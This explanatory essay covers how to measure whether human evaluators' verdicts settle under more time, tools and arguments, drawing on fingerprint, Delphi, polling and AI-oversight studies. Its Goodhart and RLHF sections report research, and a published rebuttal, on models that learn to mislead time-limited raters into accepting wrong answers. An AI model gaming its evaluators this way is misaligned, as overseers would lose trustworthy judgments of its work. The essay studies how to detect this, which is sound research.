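# Measuring whether evaluators' verdicts settle as they put in more effort

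## What is measured when effort rises and the item stays the same

When a question has no answer key, people often use careful human judgment as the standard. For example, a senior examiner decides whether two fingerprints match, and paid raters decide which of two AI-written answers is better. Researchers can test such a standard without knowing the right answer by giving evaluators more time, better tools or more arguments on the same material and recording whether their judgments change. As long as the judgments keep changing, the standard depends on when the researchers stop. Judgments that settle may still be wrong, and they may have settled only because the evaluators got tired.

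Suppose a person checks an AI-written answer to a medical question. She reads it for one minute and records "correct". The next day she gets twenty minutes and a search engine, finds that the answer misstates a dose, and records "incorrect". The answer is the *item*, which stays the same throughout. Each judgment she records is a *verdict*, which can be a category such as "correct" or a probability such as 80%. An *effort level* is a defined amount of time, tools and arguments available for judging the item, and an *effort schedule* is the planned series of effort levels from lowest to highest. Her switch from "correct" to "incorrect" is a *reversal*, which is a change of verdict category on the same item between two effort levels.

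With many verdicts and several levels, the reversals form a curve. Suppose 100 people each judge one answer at four levels: one minute, five minutes, twenty minutes with a search engine, and two hours with a search engine and written arguments on both sides. If 22 verdicts reverse at the first step, 12 at the second and 5 at the third, the *reversal curve* runs 22%, 12%, 5%. Someone who switches and later switches back counts at both steps. (The hazard of reversal, by contrast, is the probability that a verdict not yet reversed reverses at the next level.)

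The item has to stay exactly the same, because if the AI system rewrites its answer between the two readings, a new verdict may reflect the new text rather than the added effort. An argument in the answer is part of the item, but a critique that the researchers provide later is part of the effort level. The effort level describes what evaluators have available, and they may not use all of it.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, used a schedule of this kind with three levels. Volunteers gave the probability that a statement was true, then could revise it as they got more time. For estimation puzzles, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, they had 15 seconds, then 60 more, then 180 more, and could not look anything up. For claims by American politicians and journalists, the periods were 30,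 90 and 360 seconds, and volunteers could use a search engine. Volunteers often started at 50% and became more confident in one direction or the other with time, and confident first judgments were less likely to change. The slow judgments were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped, and they warn that the dataset has serious limitations.

Probabilities show changes in an evaluator's judgment that a count of reversals misses. If the cutoff between verdicts is 50%, a move from 45% to 55% counts as a reversal, but a move from 55% to 95% does not, even though it is the larger change.

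### Why the choice of verdict matters

A one-minute verdict takes little effort, so a developer can collect a great many of them and train an AI system to earn favorable ones. The system may then get better at earning these verdicts without getting better at what they were meant to measure. This problem is known as Goodhart's law. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and Strathern later gave the point its familiar form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. If the real objective behind the one-minute verdict is only what a more careful evaluator would say, it matters whether still more careful evaluators would agree, because if they wouldn't, that objective would also shift with more effort.

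How badly a measure fails when it is optimized depends on its errors. A score can be treated as the true goal plus a discrepancy. Selecting harder for high scores favors cases where the goal is high, but also cases where the discrepancy is high. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same drift in training, where probability mass concentrates on the systems that score well on the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large errors occur. In the weak form of the law, optimizing past some point is useless for the true goal, while in the strong form, which long tails favor, it does harm. A low average error rate in quick verdicts therefore offers limited reassurance, because training may find the few answers that look excellent in a one-minute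 review but are badly wrong.

Researchers who study this gap often define the true goal as the verdict people reach when they take more time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on human ratings or on an automatic imitation of them. They distinguish the ratings of individuals under time limits from an "oracle reward", which represents what developers truly want and, they write, typically comes from untimed experts. Their raters had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. Groups of three to five people without time limits had already determined the correct answers to the reading questions.

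Wen and colleagues' empirical result is disputed. They reported that in one reading setting, training raised the rate at which raters accepted wrong answers from 46.7% to 70.2%. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the automatic judge never saw the story the questions were about, and that the model under training saw so little of it that roughly 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what it saw. When they repaired this setting and retrained with a newer model, accuracy rose to 72% and the apparent gaming of the reward disappeared. They did not repeat the study with human raters, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The dispute is about how strongly that incentive operates in ordinary training. It does not affect the practice of using untimed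 human judgment as the standard, which Evans and colleagues also followed. They remark that the "ground truth" for the political claims is just an especially slow judgment by an expert fact-checker.

### Total reversals and net change

Suppose that after one minute, 60 of 100 verdicts are "yes, the answer is correct" and 40 are "no". After twenty minutes the split is still 60 to 40, but ten verdicts have changed from yes to no and ten from no to yes. The net change is zero, although 20% of the verdicts have reversed. If b verdicts out of n switch one way and c the other, the reversal rate is (b + c)/n and the net change is |b − c|/n. Survey statisticians who interview the same people twice call these the gross difference rate and the net difference rate.

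In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners pairs of prints they had compared about seven months earlier, without telling them the pairs were repeats. The counts below cover 645 repeat comparisons of prints from different sources. "Exclusion" means the examiner ruled out a common source, and "no conclusion" means the examiner did not reach a firm decision either way.

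| First verdict | Second: exclusion | Second: no conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 426 | 44 | 470 |
| No conclusion | 47 | 128 | 175 |
| Total | 473 | 172 | 645 |

Although 91 verdicts changed, or 14%, the number of exclusions only went from 470 to 473, a net change of half a percent. Someone who saw only the totals would have thought the examiners were almost perfectly consistent.

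The totals do little to narrow down how many verdicts reversed. If verdicts split 60 to 40 both times, anywhere from zero to 80% of them could have reversed, because all 40 "no" verdicts could turn into "yes" while 40 of the 60 "yes" verdicts turn into "no". For the same reason, an experiment that gives one group a minute and a different group twenty minutes can measure only net change. To count reversals, researchers have to link each verdict to an earlier verdict by the same person on the same item.

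### The same-effort control

The fingerprint examiners had neither more time nor better tools the second time, yet 14% of those verdicts still changed. People misread a case, or the case is so close to the borderline that they could decide it either way. A study that raises effort will record these changes along with any that the extra effort caused.

Judgments of AI answers can be noisier still. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one that drew on personal information about them and one that didn't. Ten of them returned after three days to judge the same stored pairs, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first rated "much better" and 17 of the 29 they had rated "slightly better", the latter not far above chance.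 If the researchers had given these ten people an extra twenty minutes and found that 32% of the preferences had not held, they would have had no grounds for attributing the changes to the extra time.

The share of verdicts that change depends partly on the rating scale. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two AI responses from one to five and later rated some pairs again in the opposite order. They repeated their exact rating of overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases. The average change across all 24 was 0.33 points, so the eight ratings that changed moved by about one point each. With two broad categories instead of five, most of those changes might have disappeared. Researchers therefore need to fix the categories before anyone looks at the data.

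A *same-effort control* is a group that judges the items again with no added effort, and its reversal rate shows how much of the change in verdicts is noise. *Excess reversal* is the reversal rate after added effort minus the control group's rate. Say 200 people each check an AI-written answer for one minute. A week later, a random half check the same answer for twenty minutes with a search engine, and the other half check it for one minute again. If 30 of 100 verdicts reverse in the twenty-minute group and 18 of 100 reverse in the one-minute group, excess reversal is 12 percentage points.

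The two groups need the same waiting time and the same mix of items, especially in difficulty. Ulery and colleagues found that examiners repeated 92% of their positive identifications on pairs they considered easy or of medium difficulty, and 69% of those on difficult pairs. A control group with easier items would make the noise look too small and the effect of effort too large. Time seems to matter less, at least for examiners. After a median of seven days, they repeated 92.2% of their decisions about whether a print was good enough to identify someone, and after seven months they repeated 89.7%.

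Excess reversal can be near zero even when more effort has a large effect on verdicts. Let p be the probability that an evaluator calls a given item correct at the lower level of effort and q the probability at the higher level, and suppose that chance affects the two verdicts independently. The control group then reverses at a rate of 2p(1 − p) and the group with more effort at a rate of p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), so excess reversal, the difference between them, is (q − p)(1 − 2p). If p is 0.8 and twenty minutes of research lower the probability to 0.1, excess reversal is 42 points. If the research instead raises it to 1, excess reversal is minus 12 points, because the research has removed noise. But if p is 0.5, excess reversal is zero whatever q is, because a guess would reverse half the time anyway. Many first judgments in the data of Evans and colleagues were at 50%, which suggests that this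 would be common. A further group that judges twice at the higher level would reveal an effect that excess reversal misses, since verdicts that research has firmed up should repeat more often than guesses do.

Sampling error is the other reason to distrust a small figure. In the example with 100 people in each half, the 95% interval around 12 points runs from roughly zero to 24. With 400 in each half, it runs from about 6 to 18. A study would need about 3,900 verdicts in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 23%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) makes a similar point about comparing AI models. If raters prefer one model 56% of the time, confirming the preference takes about 731 judgments, and a smaller study that finds no preference has not shown that the models are equal. Likewise, finding no excess reversal in a small sample is weak evidence that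 verdicts have settled.

### Settling, agreeing and being right

Whether one evaluator settles, whether different evaluators agree, and whether they are right are separate questions. Researchers who study annotation (labeling or rating data) have names for the corresponding properties at a fixed level of effort. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) uses "stability" for one annotator's consistency over time, "reproducibility" for consistency between annotators, and "accuracy" for closeness to a given standard. Low stability reduces both reproducibility and accuracy, since people who cannot repeat their own verdicts will not reliably match anyone else's or the standard. Among the fingerprint examiners, disagreement within one person was about 70% as large as disagreement between people on prints from different sources, so much of the apparent difference of opinion was individual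 inconsistency.

Researchers seldom measure whether an annotator gives the same answer when asked again. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who searched more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research, and found only 56 that reported asking the same annotator twice. One annotator whom Harvey and her coauthors interviewed said, "check over your own work? I don't know that that's ever been done." There isn't even an accepted practice for how long to wait before asking again.

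Agreement between annotators is a far more common measure of quality, and easier to misread. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can agree because they all misunderstood a concept or followed an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Two people can also settle firmly, after hours of work, on opposite verdicts about whether an answer is too blunt. Each person's reversal curve would fall to zero, but their disagreement would be unchanged.

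A verdict can be consistent in either sense and still be wrong. To check whether verdicts are correct, researchers need known-answer items, for which they know the correct verdict and the evaluators do not. The fingerprint pairs were of this type. The retest, seven months later, included 226 cases in which an examiner had wrongly ruled out a common source, and the examiners repeated the mistake in 68 of them.

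## Three views of what a settled verdict shows

Suppose 100 people judge a piece of advice that an AI system gave about a family dispute. They start with one minute each and work up to two hours with a search engine and written arguments on both sides. At the last step, only two change their verdicts, no more than would be expected if they had judged again with the same effort. The verdicts have settled, but nobody can look up whether the advice was good.

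Researchers interpret a settled verdict in three main ways. On the *scrutiny view*, a verdict that survives more scrutiny is the best available standard. On the *known-answer view*, stability counts as evidence only after researchers have checked it on items with known answers. On the *construction view*, the way researchers elicit a verdict partly creates it, so settling may show nothing about the item. The views overlap, and some writers have contributed to more than one.

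### The scrutiny view

Without an answer key, the only way to find a mistake in a verdict is to look at the item again, with more time, more information or someone arguing the other side. A verdict that stays the same after this has been tested. It may still be wrong, but anyone who rejects it has to replace it with another verdict, which will usually have had less scrutiny.

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the philosopher John Rawls asked whether there is a reasonable way to decide between people's competing interests. He proposed to collect the moral judgments that people have most reason to trust, and then to look for principles that would yield the same judgments. The judgments have to come from competent people, who among other things are always willing to reconsider in the light of further evidence and reasons. They also have to meet seven conditions:

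- The judge faces no punishment or other consequences for the decision.
- The judge does not stand to gain from it.
- The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably of an ordinary kind.
- The judge has inquired carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
- The judge feels certain.
- The judgment is stable.
- The judge did not reach it by consciously applying an ethical principle, since the judgments will later serve to test such principles.

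Rawls calls a judgment "stable" if competent judges have decided similar cases the same way at other times and places. He excludes judgments when the judges decide one way today and the other way tomorrow, or when a third say yes, a third say no and a third don't know, because nobody could reasonably be confident in them. This is stricter than requiring a flat reversal curve, since it requires agreement between judges as well as consistency from each judge. A stable judgment must also meet his other conditions. For example, people who settled firmly on a verdict about the family dispute after hearing only one of the relatives would fail the condition of careful inquiry.

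Considered judgments can also be revised. People often blame someone for a trait he could not have changed. Rawls observes that they frequently decide this judgment was mistaken when others point out a rule against such blame. He compares ethics with inductive logic, the study of how evidence supports conclusions. People cannot check the rules of evidence against a list of correct answers, but they accept these rules because they fit careful assessments of particular cases and withstand criticism. If science can rely on rules with only this kind of support, it seems odd to demand more of a verdict about advice.

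The Delphi method applies repeated judgment to groups. Members of a panel, usually experts, answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe a standard version in which this continues until the responses show some stability. Many organizers have looked for consensus instead. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, objected that a test for consensus would miss an important result, a panel that divides into two lasting camps. They proposed stopping when the distribution of answers no longer changes much between rounds. Dajani, Sincoff and Talley (1979) likewise held that researchers should check for agreement only after establishing stability. The scrutiny view therefore need not include a claim that evaluators will agree, and the result can be a split in which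 half of the 100 people settle on "good advice" and half on "bad advice".

In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin first described in 1988, a representative sample of the public puts more effort into judging an issue. Participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question competing experts, and then answer the same questions again in private. Fishkin and his colleagues take the changes to show what the public would probably conclude if everyone had this opportunity. In polls for Texas electric utilities between 1996 and 1998, participants became considerably more willing to pay more for energy efficiency and renewable power. Because a deliberative poll measures opinion only twice, it gives a single step of a reversal curve and cannot show whether further discussion would change opinions again.

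Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have made slow judgment the goal itself. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a talk about his work with Stuhlmüller, Evans describes an AI system that takes whichever action a person would approve of most after long deliberation, such as five days of thought. He responds to the objection that the target should be the truth by saying that developers ultimately care about judgments that depend on preferences and are not objectively true or false. He adds that some of the fact-checkers' verdicts he uses as the answer key for political claims are wrong. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, also want AI systems to learn the answers people would give after careful reflection, and they call for experiments on how well people judge debates.

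### The known-answer view

Someone who checks a dosage for two hours and misses an error feels much the same as someone who checks a correct dosage and finds none. Both have stopped changing their minds and can give reasons for their verdicts. Scrutiny removes only the mistakes that evaluators can find, so stable verdicts can still be wrong.

A little probability makes the argument exact. Let π be the share of verdicts that are correct before the last step of the effort schedule. Let s_c be the chance that a correct verdict survives that step without reversing, and s_w the chance that a wrong one does. Among the survivors, the share of correct verdicts is

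π s_c / (π s_c + (1 − π) s_w).

This is larger than π only if s_c is larger than s_w. Suppose 70% of verdicts are correct and correct verdicts survive 95% of the time. If wrong verdicts survive 60% of the time, about 79% of the survivors are correct. If wrong verdicts also survive 95% of the time, the figure stays at 70%, so survival is no evidence that a verdict is correct. The second case still looks better on a reversal curve, because only 5% of verdicts reverse, compared with 15.5% in the first. Researchers have to know which verdicts are correct to tell the two cases apart.

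In the fingerprint retest by Ulery and colleagues, examiners repeated 91% of their correct exclusions but only 30% of their wrong ones, so a repeated exclusion was fairly good evidence that it was correct. However, the examiners were judging again with the same effort, not more.

The results for political claims in Evans's talk are less encouraging. In a pilot study with cutoffs at 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds, the share of participants who moved from one side of 50% to the other was 12% in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the fourth. The average of the slowest judgments matched the fact-checkers on only 65% of claims, compared with 52% for always giving the more common answer, even though the low rates of switching might suggest that the verdicts had nearly settled. Even the most accurate fifth of participants did not improve after about 200 seconds.

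In *The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models*, Cotra (2021) built a research program for AI around this concern. As AI systems come to know more than the people who oversee them, those people may be unable to tell good work from work that merely looks good. Cotra proposed practicing on tasks where a model knows more than some people but experts can still check the result, a design known as *sandwiching*. The non-experts try to get good results from the model with whatever time, tools and AI assistance the method being tested allows, but without the experts' help. The experts then judge how well they did. If the non-experts reach confident, stable verdicts that the experts reject, researchers can see that the method has failed and learn from it. Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, adopted this design and tried it with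 people who answered difficult questions while consulting an unreliable AI assistant.

Sackman (1975), in *Delphi Critique*, had made a similar demand of expert panels. He worked at the RAND Corporation, where Delphi originated, and examined about 150 Delphi studies. He argued that the accuracy of their estimates remains suspect until researchers link the questions to objective criteria that others can verify independently. More rounds can't replace this check, since in Brockhoff's experiment with bankers, reported in *The Delphi Method*, panels had usually reached their best results by the third round and sometimes got worse afterward.

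The known-answer view can be defended even though answer keys are often human judgments too. Some keys are produced in other ways. Evans and his collaborators used a computer program to generate their estimation puzzles together with the answers, and the makers of a fingerprint test can record whose finger left each print. Even when a key is a human verdict, the people who produced it are unlikely to share all of the evaluators' mistakes if they worked separately and for longer. The view needs only a record, not a key for every question, of how often the same procedure has led similar evaluators to settle on wrong answers in cases that could be checked.

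### The construction view

Asking whether a settled verdict is correct assumes that the item has some property for the verdict to get right. On the construction view, this assumption is doubtful for many of the items people most want to judge. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. After two decades of experiments, Slovic thinks people often form their preferences only when asked for them, as the third umpire does with his calls.

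In one of these experiments, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered pairs of bets to people on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. The safer bet in one pair gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. When people chose between the two, they split about evenly. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. People probably pay more attention to the amounts of money when they set a price, and give more weight to the chances of winning when they choose.

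Psychologists call this pattern a preference reversal. It differs from a reversal between effort levels because the form of the question changes, while the amount of effort can stay the same. The economists Grether and Plott listed 13 possible objections to the finding and ran experiments designed to discredit it, with controls that included special incentives, but the pattern remained. Other researchers later eliminated it in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who holds the scrutiny view could say that the participants had worked out what they really wanted. But people who lose money when two of their answers conflict have a reason to make them match, whether or not they had a preference to discover.

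Physical measurement does not have this problem. As Slovic notes, a pan balance and a sliding scale agree about which of two objects is heavier. But when Irwin and colleagues studied preferences for public goods, they found that 41% of respondents chose cleaner air over a better computer yet put a higher cash value on the computer. The same could happen with AI outputs. If one developer has people choose between two answers and another has them score each answer separately, both developers' reversal curves might fall to zero while their rankings remain opposite.

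Some evaluators may not have an opinion to begin with. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, compared the answers the same Americans gave to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, people gave answers four years apart that matched about as well as answers two years apart. If they had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart would have matched less well. Converse inferred that a minority had firm opinions and that the rest answered more or less at random. Critics such as Achen later blamed much of the instability on vague questions. If Converse was right, the second group had no opinions for more effort to uncover, and any verdict they settled on would be one they had formed during the study.

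Reasons can come after a verdict as well as before it. In the first choice-blindness experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They sometimes used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked the person why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps and explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had. An evaluator's written justification is therefore weak evidence that the reasons in it produced the verdict.

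A group can construct a verdict together. Sackman charged that Delphi yields "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus", and he illustrated this with the autokinetic effect. In a dark room, a stationary point of light appears to move, and when people estimate the movement aloud in a group, their estimates converge. Scheibe and colleagues, who favored stability as the rule for stopping, shared some of this worry. Their participants mostly saw how others had voted and little of why, and those who moved closest to the majority tended to be less satisfied with the process. Scheibe and colleagues warned that panelists may give in on paper but keep their original opinion.

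Careful elicitation can still be useful. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic compare the designers of environmental value surveys to architects, who help people build a defensible expression of value. Others had thought of them as archaeologists, who uncover values that already exist. Simon and colleagues (2008) use the same contrast to describe how people change their preferences while making decisions. A verdict built this way could deserve respect if the process was good, for example because it set out every important consideration. Slovic also limits the claim that people construct their preferences to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Whether a dose is misstated, for example, does not depend on how anyone asks about it.

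### What would decide between them

A survey by Hobbhahn and Landgrebe, part of a 2022 research program on AI safety, suggests that researchers cannot avoid the extra work by asking people where more thought would lead them. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked about 1,000 American online workers for their views on contested moral questions and on seven ways of settling them, including democracy, debate between experts and thinking for a long time. Participants considered each procedure both without further details and in an imagined future where everyone is well-meaning, highly educated and smarter than anyone alive today. On average they expected every procedure to favor their present opinion, and they typically answered that the results would be "a bit more like" their own view. Yet about 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral and about 45% strongly disagreed, and people on opposite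 sides cannot both be right about which way deliberation would go.

Participants were more open-minded than this expectation suggests, though the sample did not represent the country. Even when they had to assume that a procedure would contradict their own view on abortion, they leaned toward accepting the result for six of the seven procedures. This gives some support to the scrutiny view, since people appear to grant careful deliberation some authority even when it goes against them. The support is limited because people could accept a process that leads to the wrong answer.

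What a settled verdict shows depends on how it settled. One disputed point is *take-up*, the extent to which evaluators use the extra time, tools or arguments they get. In Evans's pilot, participants mostly used much less time than they had, so the low rate of changes in the last period may partly reflect people who had already moved on, rather than verdicts that survived scrutiny. A related worry is *exhaustion*, in which verdicts stop changing because evaluators have stopped working on the item. It produces the same flat curve as *stabilization*, in which evaluators are still working and would respond to new evidence.

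Repeated questions may also create the stability they are supposed to measure. *Carryover* is the effect of an evaluator's earlier verdict on their later verdict on the same item. If people defend their first verdict, as we would expect on the construction view, verdicts will look more settled among people who have already given one than among people who see the item for the first time with the same resources. *Conformity* has a similar effect in groups, where verdicts move together because evaluators follow one another rather than the reasons given. The scrutiny view would be better supported if people who judged alone, and only once, reached the same verdicts as those who had answered repeatedly or in a group.

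The scrutiny view and the known-answer view disagree mainly about how often stable verdicts are wrong. If wrong verdicts reverse under scrutiny much more often than correct ones in many different settings, it is reasonable to trust stability without checking each time that stable verdicts are accurate, but if wrong verdicts last as long as correct ones, stability is not evidence of accuracy.

Results of either kind would come from items with known answers, so people also disagree about *transfer*, meaning whether the results hold for items without an answer key. *The Delphi Method* gives some reason for doubt, since it reports that those of Brockhoff's bankers who did well on factual questions did not reliably do well on forecasts. Forecasts can at least be checked against what happens, but the advice about the family dispute may never be checked that way.

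## Raising time, tools and arguments on fixed items

In the earlier example, a person called a medical answer correct after one minute and incorrect after twenty minutes with a search engine. She may have caught the misstated dose because she read more slowly, or because she could look it up. If she had also read a critique of the answer, the critique might have changed her mind. The recorded reversal would be the same in each case, but the cause matters to anyone who wants to use careful verdicts as a standard.

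Giving evaluators only more time shows what they can work out from the item and what they already know. If the extra time changes a verdict, the quick verdict was probably a slip, a guess or an unfinished calculation. A search engine adds facts that the evaluator lacked, so its effect depends on both the results it returns and the person using it. Arguments add considerations that another person has chosen. They can help an evaluator find a flaw she would never have looked for, but they can also lead her to a wrong verdict.

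A verdict can settle under one kind of effort and still change under another. For example, an evaluator who has thought about a drug dose for an hour may gain nothing from thinking longer, yet change her verdict within seconds of seeing the manufacturer's leaflet.

### Cumulative and factorial schedules

In a *cumulative schedule*, each level keeps everything available at the level below and adds to it. The earlier example, with four levels from one minute to two hours, used one. The same people can go through all the levels, much as people look into a question in ordinary life, and this gives a reversal curve with several steps. But the 12 reversals between five and twenty minutes came after evaluators got both four times as long and a search engine, so we can't tell which change mattered.

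A *factorial design* varies each kind of effort separately and includes every combination. Suppose 400 people judge an AI-written answer for one minute. A week later, researchers randomly assign 100 of them to each of four conditions and count the verdicts that reverse:

| Second judgment | No search engine | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 18% | 19% |
| Twenty minutes | 20% | 30% |

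The one-minute condition without a search engine is the same-effort control. A study that compared it only with twenty minutes and a search engine would find an excess reversal of 12 percentage points, but could not separate the effect of time from that of the search engine. In the full table, time alone adds 2 points and the search engine alone adds 1. The other 9 points, which statisticians call an *interaction*, appear only when people have both, because a search engine is of little use to someone who has a minute to read the answer and decide.

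Adding arguments would double the number of conditions to eight, but estimating the average effect of each factor would not take twice as many participants. Every participant contributes to every comparison, because half of them have extra time, half have the search engine and half have the arguments. Estimating an interaction as precisely as the average effect of time, however, takes four times as many people in a two-by-two design. With 100 people in each condition, the 9 points in the table could easily be due to chance.

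Each person gives only two verdicts, so this design also shows just one step of a reversal curve. One compromise is to add the kinds of effort cumulatively, in a random order for each person, so that some people get the search engine before the arguments and others get the arguments first. If arguments cause many reversals before people have searched but few afterward, the arguments were probably supplying much the same information as the search engine.

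Studies of AI judges can mix up causes in the same way. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares ways of getting AI models to notice facts missing from clinical notes. A staged procedure did better than simpler designs, but its checks used step-by-step reasoning and the simpler designs did not. The researchers therefore reran the two-stage version on the same 38 test pairs with only the reasoning removed, and concluded that the extra reasoning had not caused the gain.

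### More time, with and without a search engine

In a 2018 joint project of Oxford University and the research organization Ought, Evans and colleagues gave evaluators more time on two tasks, with a search engine available for only one of them.

| | Estimation puzzles | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | No | Yes |
| Successive periods | 15, 60 and 180 seconds | 30, 90 and 360 seconds |
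| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| Volunteers | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Median questions per volunteer | 5 | 5 |

Volunteers could improve on the puzzles only by thinking and calculating. On the political claims, each added period gave them more time both to think and to search, so the study cannot separate the effects of thinking and searching. It also had no control that held effort constant.

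Evans and colleagues wanted to train algorithms to predict slow judgments from fast ones, but concluded that the two were too similar. They also struggled to tell skilled volunteers from lucky ones, and on the puzzles they could not rule out that the best two-thirds of volunteers were all equally accurate. They recommend tasks that need more thinking and research, and in which a little more work yields a slightly better answer, because people avoid extra work that is unlikely to help. They also suggest collecting far more judgments from each person, offering practice questions, and asking for richer responses than a probability chosen from 20 options.

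The small gap may also reflect how short the schedule was. Anyone who used all the time available spent just over four minutes on a puzzle or eight minutes on a political claim. Ought estimates on its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, that a slow judgment could take five hours of deliberation and research.

The earlier pilot, which Evans describes in his talk, shows why researchers should not compare kinds of effort by reversal rates alone. Participants changed sides about as often on the puzzles (13%, 13% and 6% in successive periods) as on the political claims. But accuracy rose by 20 points on the puzzles, from 59% for the average of the quickest judgments to 79% for the average of the slowest, and by only 9 points on the political claims. This may be partly because a change of mind counted only if someone crossed from one side of 50% to the other. Most people started at exactly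 50% on the puzzles, so many of them could move to the right answer without being counted.

In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effect of looking for evidence from the effect of reading it. They had American crowd workers rate how misleading 368 news articles were. Some workers only read the article. Others also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. A third group read up to four of those links, including the most popular choices of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Searching and reading links both reduced partisan disagreement, but the workers who searched agreed most with professional journalists.

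The apparent advantage of searching over reading what others have found may reflect differences in who passed the qualification stage. Only 28% of the people assigned to search passed, compared with 41% of those who only had to read the article and 39% of those who read links. The remaining searchers may have been more capable or more conscientious to begin with, as Resnick and colleagues point out. Researchers could reduce this problem by having everyone pass the same qualification test before assigning them to a condition.

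Search can also make verdicts worse. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with recent news articles, using professional fact-checkers' ratings as the standard. In the first, people encouraged to search online were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In the second, each person judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly rated it false or misleading, 17.6% switched to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true switched the other way. A reversal curve would not distinguish between these two kinds of switch.

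The effect appears to depend on what people find. In another of the experiments, belief in false articles rose among people whose search results included at least 10% unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. People were not randomly assigned to these results, so the comparison does not prove that the results caused the difference. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. With different material, searching can instead lower belief. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people who had watched misleading videos rated their content less credible after searching online, with the average falling from 2.2 to 1.9.

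"Twenty minutes with a search engine" can mean quite different things for two evaluators. Researchers should save the queries and results or, if they want a fixed effort level, give everyone the same archived pages. Saving the queries and results matters more when months pass between effort levels, since the web may have changed.

Better tools may also lead people to spend less time. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers were correct. Those with automated tools that supplied supporting information were faster than those with only the source document, and average accuracy did not differ significantly. If researchers call the condition with the tools "higher effort", they are applying that label to the people who spent less time.

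### A quick answer followed by a free one

Psychologists can also reduce the minimum effort in a schedule by preventing people from deliberating at all. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) did this in *Fake news, fast and slow* with the *two-response method*, in which people answer a question under pressure and then answer it again freely. Of the 1,635 online participants, 1,012 judged political headlines and 623 judged politically neutral ones in a preliminary experiment.

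In the main experiment, each person saw 16 headlines from social media, half of them true, and answered yes or no to whether each accurately described a real event. People in the two-response group first had to memorize a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid, which left them less attention for reasoning. They then had seven seconds to answer, the average reading time in a test with 104 other people. Afterward, they saw the headline again without a deadline or dots and gave a final answer. A separate group gave only one answer, without constraints, which lets researchers check whether giving a quick answer first affects the later one.

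People believed false headlines less in their final answers than in their quick ones, but believed true headlines about as much. Deliberation did not make them more partisan, although one theory is that people reason mainly to defend their own side. People answering under pressure also believed false headlines more than the single-response group did. The two groups were made up of different people, so a second look at the headline cannot explain this difference.

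For the second answer, the deadline and the dot memory task are removed and the headline is shown again. Changing all three together is acceptable if researchers want to know the overall effect of deliberation. To find out whether time or attention mattered more, they would need a factorial design that varies the deadline and the memory task separately. Effort also varies between people on the second answer, because one person may think for three seconds and another for a minute. With only two answers, researchers cannot tell whether a third would be different.

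Researchers who use time pressure must also decide which answers to keep. Bago and colleagues excluded the 4.1% of trials in which people missed the deadline. They had also planned to exclude trials in which people misremembered the dots, but people who did better on a test of reflective reasoning also remembered the dots better. Excluding those trials would have skewed the sample toward good reasoners, so they kept those trials in. The conclusions were the same either way.

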